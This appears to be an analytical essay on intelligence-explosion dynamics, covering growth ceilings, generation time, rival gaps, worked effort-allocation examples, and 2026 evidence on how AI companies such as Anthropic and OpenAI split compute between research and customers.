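A system that starts near a ceiling gains little from the kind of effort that the ceiling restricts. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) lists several ceilings that an AI might reach. The furthest is the limit of intelligence itself, since even a perfect reasoner needs experiments and can't predict every chaotic system. Well before that, an AI could be limited by the best possible silicon chip, the best possible neural network, or the information in its training data. It might stall even earlier because of a weakness in the AI that began the process, so two explosions with different starting systems could end at different levels.

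Ceilings on single components are easier to reach. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of the low-level code that runs calculations on a chip. If this code is already at 50% of its maximum efficiency, further work can at most double its speed. They also consider two necessary processes, only one of which AI is good at improving. If both use the same amount of compute at first, reducing that one's compute use to zero halves the total, and progress then stops. An AI that put all its early effort into the work it did best could progress quickly at first and then have to start on the harder component from scratch.

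Ord adds a limit based on what he calls the generation time, the time needed to go once around a feedback loop. It might be decades for replacing today's chip-printing machines, months for improving the main training run, and seconds for improving the scaffolding around a model. The fastest loops change only a small part of the system, so he expects them to run out of improvements quickly.

He illustrates why generation time matters with a model by Ray Solomonoff, an early AI researcher. In the model, AI takes over the work of making computers faster, and each doubling of speed halves the time to the next. If the first doubling takes two years, the second takes one and the third six months, and the speed becomes infinite after four years. If no cycle can take less than three months, computers are only 32 times as fast after four years. From then on they become 16 times faster each year, which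 is still extremely rapid growth but no longer accelerates.

Ord proves that growth can't reach infinity in finite time unless the generation time shrinks towards zero fast enough, however large each improvement is. Once a system's generations are as short as possible, extra effort can make improvements larger but not more frequent. An AI that starts with long generations, such as training runs that take months, may therefore gain more from shortening them than from slightly improving the next model's design.

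### Rivals close behind

Accelerating growth widens the capability gap between two identical projects even if the time gap between them stays the same. In the two-year example, if a rival starts three months later, the leader's software is about four times as good as the rival's in month 3, nine times as good in month 12 and 58 times as good in month 18. Ord warns that this makes it more likely that one project will win outright.

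A close rival also limits how much the leader's choice can affect the date of the first explosion. If the leader in this example gave up research, the rival would reach an explosion three months later than the leader would have. A project with no rivals could delay the explosion indefinitely.

Gan cites estimates by the AI Futures Project that the leading country is four to eight months ahead of its closest rival, and that the rival would need about a year to catch up if the leader stopped, so the rival is moving at one to two thirds of the leader's pace. With λ = 0.5, the leader could match the faster of these paces by putting 44% of its effort into research, and use the rest for customers or safety work without losing its lead. That calculation is fragile because the rival's pace partly depends on the leader. Tomasik notes that a competitor who is catching up knows what to aim for and can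 copy existing designs. A leader that publishes its methods, or whose products are easy to imitate, could divert less effort from research.

### Three worked starts

The comparison below is an original illustration, not a published forecast. It applies the earlier growth equation, with λ = 0.5 and β = 0.4, to three invented sets of starting conditions. Each case assumes that effort is used badly for the first year.

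| | Lone system on little hardware | Company with many chips and automated software research | Economy with automated chip design and factories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best early use of effort | Paid work, to buy hardware | Software research | Chip factories, alongside software research |
| Time to explosion | 19.5 years | 2 years | 3.9 years |
| Mistake in the first year | Research on its own software | Paid work that adds 10% to its chips | No work on factories |
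| Delay | 12 months | 11 months | 10 months |
| Delay as a share of the original time | 5% | 45% | 22% |

The lone system has one ten-thousandth as many chips as a project that would take nine years at today's pace of software progress. By the growth equation, its research is a hundredth as fast, so it would take about 910 years if it worked only on its own software. If full-time paid work lets it double its hardware every year, its best plan is to do paid work for 16.6 years and then research for 2.9 years. Starting with a year of research would achieve almost nothing and delay the plan by a year.

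This mistake would affect the system but not the world, because the larger project would reach the explosion about ten years earlier with or without it.

The company is the one in the earlier two-year example, where AI does all the software research on a fixed stock of chips. Paid work is a poor use of its first year because it already has so many chips. Money that would double a stock of 1,000 chips would add only 1% to a stock of 100,000. Spending the full year on paid work would bring the explosion forward only if the earnings more than quadrupled the company's chips.

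An 11-month delay would also be longer than the four-to-eight-month lead that Gan cites. Splitting its effort evenly between research and customers for that year would delay the company by only the three and a half months calculated earlier, which is shorter than that lead.

In the economy, software progress starts at today's pace, so the explosion would take nine years without new chips. If AI puts 20% of its effort into factories that open after a year and then double the stock of chips every six months, the explosion comes after 3.9 years, even though less effort goes into software. Doubling every six months means fourfold growth a year, slightly faster than the recent growth of the world's stock, which Cunningham and colleagues estimate at about 3.3-fold a year.

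In this economy, waiting until the second year to start building the factories causes a ten-month delay. Neglecting software research in the first year, while the factories are under construction, causes a delay of less than two months, because the company of AIs can do far more research once the new chips arrive.

If software research alone would produce an explosion in two years, as in the company's case, the same factory programme would bring it forward by less than six weeks. Starting the factories a year late would then be worse than not building them.

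## Where AI effort goes in 2026

The earlier worked examples used invented figures for how AI companies divide their effort. Companies rarely publish the real figures, and the best evidence comes from the financial accounts they disclose when they go public.

### Inside the research budget

MiniMax and Z.ai, two Chinese AI companies, listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026 and disclosed what they had spent on compute for research and development. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) compared this spending with the cost of each company's final training runs, which produced its released models. They calculated that cost by converting Epoch AI's estimates of the computation each run took into dollars, using assumptions about chip utilization and rental prices.

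| Company | Period | Compute spending on research and development | Share for final training runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | about $5 billion | 9.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |

The rest of the money paid for experiments, training data generated by other models, and models that the companies never released. These estimates are rough. For example, Hailuo 02, a video model that makes up about 40% of MiniMax's training total, could have cost anywhere from $5 million to $51 million. Experiments leave chips idle more often than final runs do, so they account for a smaller share of the computation than of the spending.

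A company can therefore move a lot of compute around within its research budget. If OpenAI had given up all other research uses of its compute in 2024, it could have made its training runs about ten times as large without buying more chips. In Davidson's framework, that would close a tenfold gap. However, the larger runs could have used only methods OpenAI had already tested.

These figures also cast doubt on the assumption in Whitfill and Wu's study of bottlenecks that research compute was a third of training compute at every company. Spending outside the final training runs is about nine times the cost of those runs at OpenAI, seven times at Z.ai and three and a half times at MiniMax. These categories don't exactly match the study's, but the ratio clearly varies between companies.

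### Research or customers

The most detailed figures so far on how a leading developer divides its compute between research and customers come from Anthropic's 2026 filing to sell shares. The table uses a partly estimated breakdown from Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*.

| | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All compute and infrastructure | $2.33 billion | $8.95 billion |
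| Serving paying customers, at most | 44% | 27% |
| Free access to Claude, at most | 5% | 7% |
| Training, research and internal use, at least | 52% | 66% |
| Revenue | $1.16 billion | $16.29 billion |

Two thirds only approximates the share of effort, θ, because the category includes any work Claude does for Anthropic's own staff, and research on safety as well as on capabilities. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) was to include a check of how the company split its compute between capabilities and safety, but Anthropic ended the check before METR had reached a conclusion.

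Anthropic's spending on research compute rose almost fivefold in a year. The company's larger budget alone would have raised this spending 3.8-fold, and giving research a larger share than in 2025 raised it another 29%. In the growth equation with λ = 0.5, the larger budget would roughly double the pace of research, and the larger share would add another 13%. So at this company, budget growth has recently mattered far more than how the budget was divided.

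Customers paid for much of that growth. Anthropic spent $2.38 billion on compute to serve them and earned nearly seven times as much in revenue. After serving costs, partner fees and marketing, it had about $10.7 billion left. It spent $5.9 billion on research compute. Cunningham and colleagues' observation that investors pay for most of the laboratories' spending no longer fits Anthropic well. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Heads Into IPO With $567M Operating Loss, 1,127% Revenue Growth* reports an operating profit of nearly $1 billion in the second quarter and a loss of $567 million in the third. Anthropic blamed the loss mainly on $5 billion of compute secured through short-term deals, which cost much more than long-term ones. *GATE* has a similar penalty for expanding quickly.

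Anthropic told investors that customers want more compute than it has, and that all its work draws on the same pool of compute. It could therefore have earned more in the short term by doing less research. It did not disclose how it decides how much compute goes to research.

There is no comparable breakdown for OpenAI in 2026, and its filing to list its shares is confidential. Epoch AI puts OpenAI's compute commitments for the year at about $50 billion, roughly three times its 2025 budget, but doesn't divide them between research and customers. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* summarises OpenAI's reported accounts for 2025, which show revenue of $13 billion and costs of $34 billion. In 2025 OpenAI was still spending upfront in the hope of earning later, like the planner in *GATE* and unlike Anthropic in 2026.

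### How much of the research Claude does

Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code contributions in September, according to the company's filing, as reported in Infobae's *Claude ya escribe el 90% del código de Anthropic* (2026). In the third quarter, the average Anthropic engineer contributed over 45 times as much code per day as in 2024.

Research has not sped up 45-fold. In a METR note of July 2026, when Anthropic's figure was only eightfold, Kwa explained why such figures can be misleading. Suppose researchers spend half their time writing code and half on other work, such as choosing experiments, and need the two in fixed proportions. If coding became instant, they could spend all their time on the other work, but they would get only twice as much done and need only twice as much code.

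The eightfold rise in code must therefore have another explanation, and Kwa found two that fit. AI may have made coding at least 23 times faster, with most of the extra code worth little, or it may have sped up coding much less, with the extra code being valuable. We can't tell which is right from the amount of code alone. This is Kwa's own view, and some of his colleagues at METR disagree with his assumptions.

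Anthropic tried to measure research more directly in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026. It used ratings by its own models to estimate the share of its AI research and development that Claude led under human supervision. The estimate rose from under 1% for February to 26% for August.

The models that produced the ratings come from the same company as the model they judged, and may share that model's mistakes about who was leading a project. Claude's share of the progress may also differ from the share of the work it leads. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training on its own, which suggests that much of the 26% is work on other parts.

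An internal test points in the same direction as the rising share. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that, in choosing what to do next at difficult points in real research sessions, Claude matched the human researcher's judgement 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. The test measures research taste, which may matter more than code once experiments are the bottleneck.

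*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes an extrapolation by Benjamin Todd in which Claude leads most of Anthropic's research by mid-2027 and does nearly all of it by the end of the year. That is a long way to extend a trend that was close to zero in February, and the work that people still lead may be the hardest to hand over to AI.

The 26% is closer to the automation fraction, f, than to θ, because Anthropic could raise it by giving Claude more responsibility, without moving chips away from customers. In Tadepalli's model, an AI that can do about a quarter of research tasks can at most roughly double research output, however many copies run. That ceiling is close to the speed-up METR found.

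### How much faster the models are improving

METR investigated Anthropic for eleven weeks, from August to October 2026. Its staff interviewed about 15 people and studied internal data on test scores, compute, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but said it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast. Most of the team held this view by the end, though some disagreement remained.

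The main public evidence comes from Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Scores for Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). That estimate includes unreleased models. Anthropic's earlier estimate, which left out the newest of them, was 1.7 times.

The result depends on the method used. Other ways of analysing the scores give results from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gives 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make the later rise look steeper, or that Anthropic's models may be less tuned to the tests than other companies' models. The index also covers tasks that are easy to check, so progress on less clearly defined work could be slower. However, METR saw signs that some growth rates had risen further in recent months.

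METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, and guesses that AI's help accounts for about 80% of the speedup. If so, without AI's help Anthropic would now be improving its models at about 1.2 times the old pace, and AI multiplies that by about 1.7.

Staff gave much higher estimates. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that employees using the most capable internal model thought they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. METR treated these informal polls as very weak evidence. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that this was partly because people put little effort into their answers and because one person's gain doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount.

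The two numbers may still be consistent. If 12 times the labour makes research 1.7 times as fast, the exponent on labour is about 0.2, within the range Kwa used in his forecasting model. Diverting half the AI labour, but none of the chips for experiments, would then slow research by only 14%. If staff are really three times as productive, the exponent is nearly 0.5 and the same diversion would slow research by 28%. How much the division of labour matters at Anthropic therefore depends on how much more productive staff have become, which the polls measure badly.

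METR saw better evidence, including Anthropic's records of how its algorithms had improved and how much it spent on running AI agents. An outsider could start to estimate the returns to research inside one company from figures like these. But Anthropic could redact anything that was not public, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, including the estimates of algorithmic progress and the details of possible bottlenecks. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, wrote that publishing what drives the speed-up would be commercially sensitive and might help others go faster. In his reply, reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check.

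The public therefore has to trust METR's judgement on whether compute for experiments limits research, which is the most important question here. METR saw no sign of a bottleneck that would stop further progress within 12 months. But its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it received more information, and it has little confidence in its current view.

### Anthropic's own threshold

Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at AI doubling the pace of progress. In a public report in August, the company estimated that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of less than two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version, in which Anthropic's central estimate was just below two and the company thought it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated that one of the private report's main indicators implied a factor of 1.97. In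 its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the threshold.

On 9 November, Anthropic judged that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold. The next day, it told investors that the company had met it, "based on what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress. Zinner (2026) points out in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that both statements can be true, because the first is about a single model and the second is about where the company expects its research to go.

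The announcement is therefore weak evidence that AI has already doubled the pace. METR's central estimates of AI's contribution are a little below a doubling, with wide margins of error in both directions. Anthropic also warned investors that its measurements lag, so it might not detect a sharp acceleration until afterward.

### Customers and mathematics

OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly users in its *DevDay 2026 Recap* in September. Serving customers can pay for research, as Anthropic's accounts show, but it can also help improve a competitor's AI. Denain and Wu note that, according to Anthropic, MiniMax collected more than 13 million exchanges with Claude to train its own models. This may be one reason MiniMax could spend a larger share of its research budget on final training runs, since a company that copies what works needs fewer experiments. Z.ai, which is also behind the leaders,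 doesn't show the same pattern.

Mathematics is further from self-improvement, since nobody pays for most proofs. But some mathematical results concern the calculations that AI runs on, such as multiplying matrices, which are rectangular tables of numbers. Multiplying two very large n-by-n matrices the way schools teach it takes about n³ steps. Decades of work had lowered the exponent from 3 to about 2.37, and in October 2026 OpenAI published a method that lowers it to 2.25. On 24 November, OpenAI released an AI-generated proof that no method can have a lower exponent, which Andreas Maier describes in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (2026).

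Language models spend most of their computation multiplying matrices, so the new method could be a large gain for AI if its constant factor is small enough. For n = 10,000, a typical size in a large model, n^2.25 is a thousandth of n³. But if the new method takes C × n^2.25 steps, it is faster than the school method, which takes about n³, only when n is greater than C^(4/3).

| Constant factor (C) | Matrix size above which the new method wins |
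|---|---|
| 100 | about 460 |
| 1,000 | 10,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 100,000,000 |

Earlier record-holding methods for matrix multiplication had constFactors so large that nobody uses them. Practical software mostly uses the n³ method, which suits the way chips store and move numbers. A low exponent alone therefore doesn't speed up training. AlphaEvolve's far more modest work on the matrix multiplications used to train Gemini cut training time by 1%, and Google could use it immediately.

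If engineers did find a practical version, and it halved the computation needed for all AI work, software efficiency would double once. Ordinary software research achieves the same in about four to eight months, at the recent rate of progress estimated earlier (threefold to tenfold a year). Such a discovery could bring an intelligence explosion forward by months, but it could not sustain one, because the November proof rules out any further reduction in the exponent.

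Work on mathematics is hard to classify because it may help AI more reliably as training data for the next model than through the theorems it produces. When an internal model works on a theorem for a week, the company would probably record that work as research or internal use, although the theorem may do nothing for AI.

### A division that nobody has tested

No company has deliberately changed how it divides its AI effort and published what happened to the pace of improvement. Anthropic's share of compute for research, its total budget and the ability of its models all rose in the same year, and its models then improved faster, but the figures don't show how much the larger research share contributed. Comparing companies doesn't help much either, because OpenAI's current split is not public and each company started with different models, staff and chips.

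A political agreement might provide a test. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that on 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on AI companies to improve their models more slowly. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him, while President Trump and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, did not.

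Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose pacing AI development by changing what companies use their chips for. Each company would log every job its chips run and the job's purpose, then publish the totals. In their example, the share of compute for capabilities research falls from 66% to 20%, and 51% goes to customers. They think thorough auditing could keep the error in the published shares to about 6%, even if companies tried to cheat.

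In the growth equation, the effect of this cut depends on λ. Research would run at 30% of its former pace if λ is 1, 55% if λ is 0.5, and 79% if λ is 0.2. These predictions are far enough apart that even a rough measurement could show which is closest.

The test would have to be quick or account for growth in total compute. Anthropic's spending on compute rose 3.8-fold in a year. If a company's stock of chips grew that fast, and it cut the share used for research from 66% to 20%, its research compute would return to its previous level after about 11 months. Randomly giving research teams different amounts of compute or AI labour, as in the experiments proposed earlier, avoids this problem because all the teams work over the same period.
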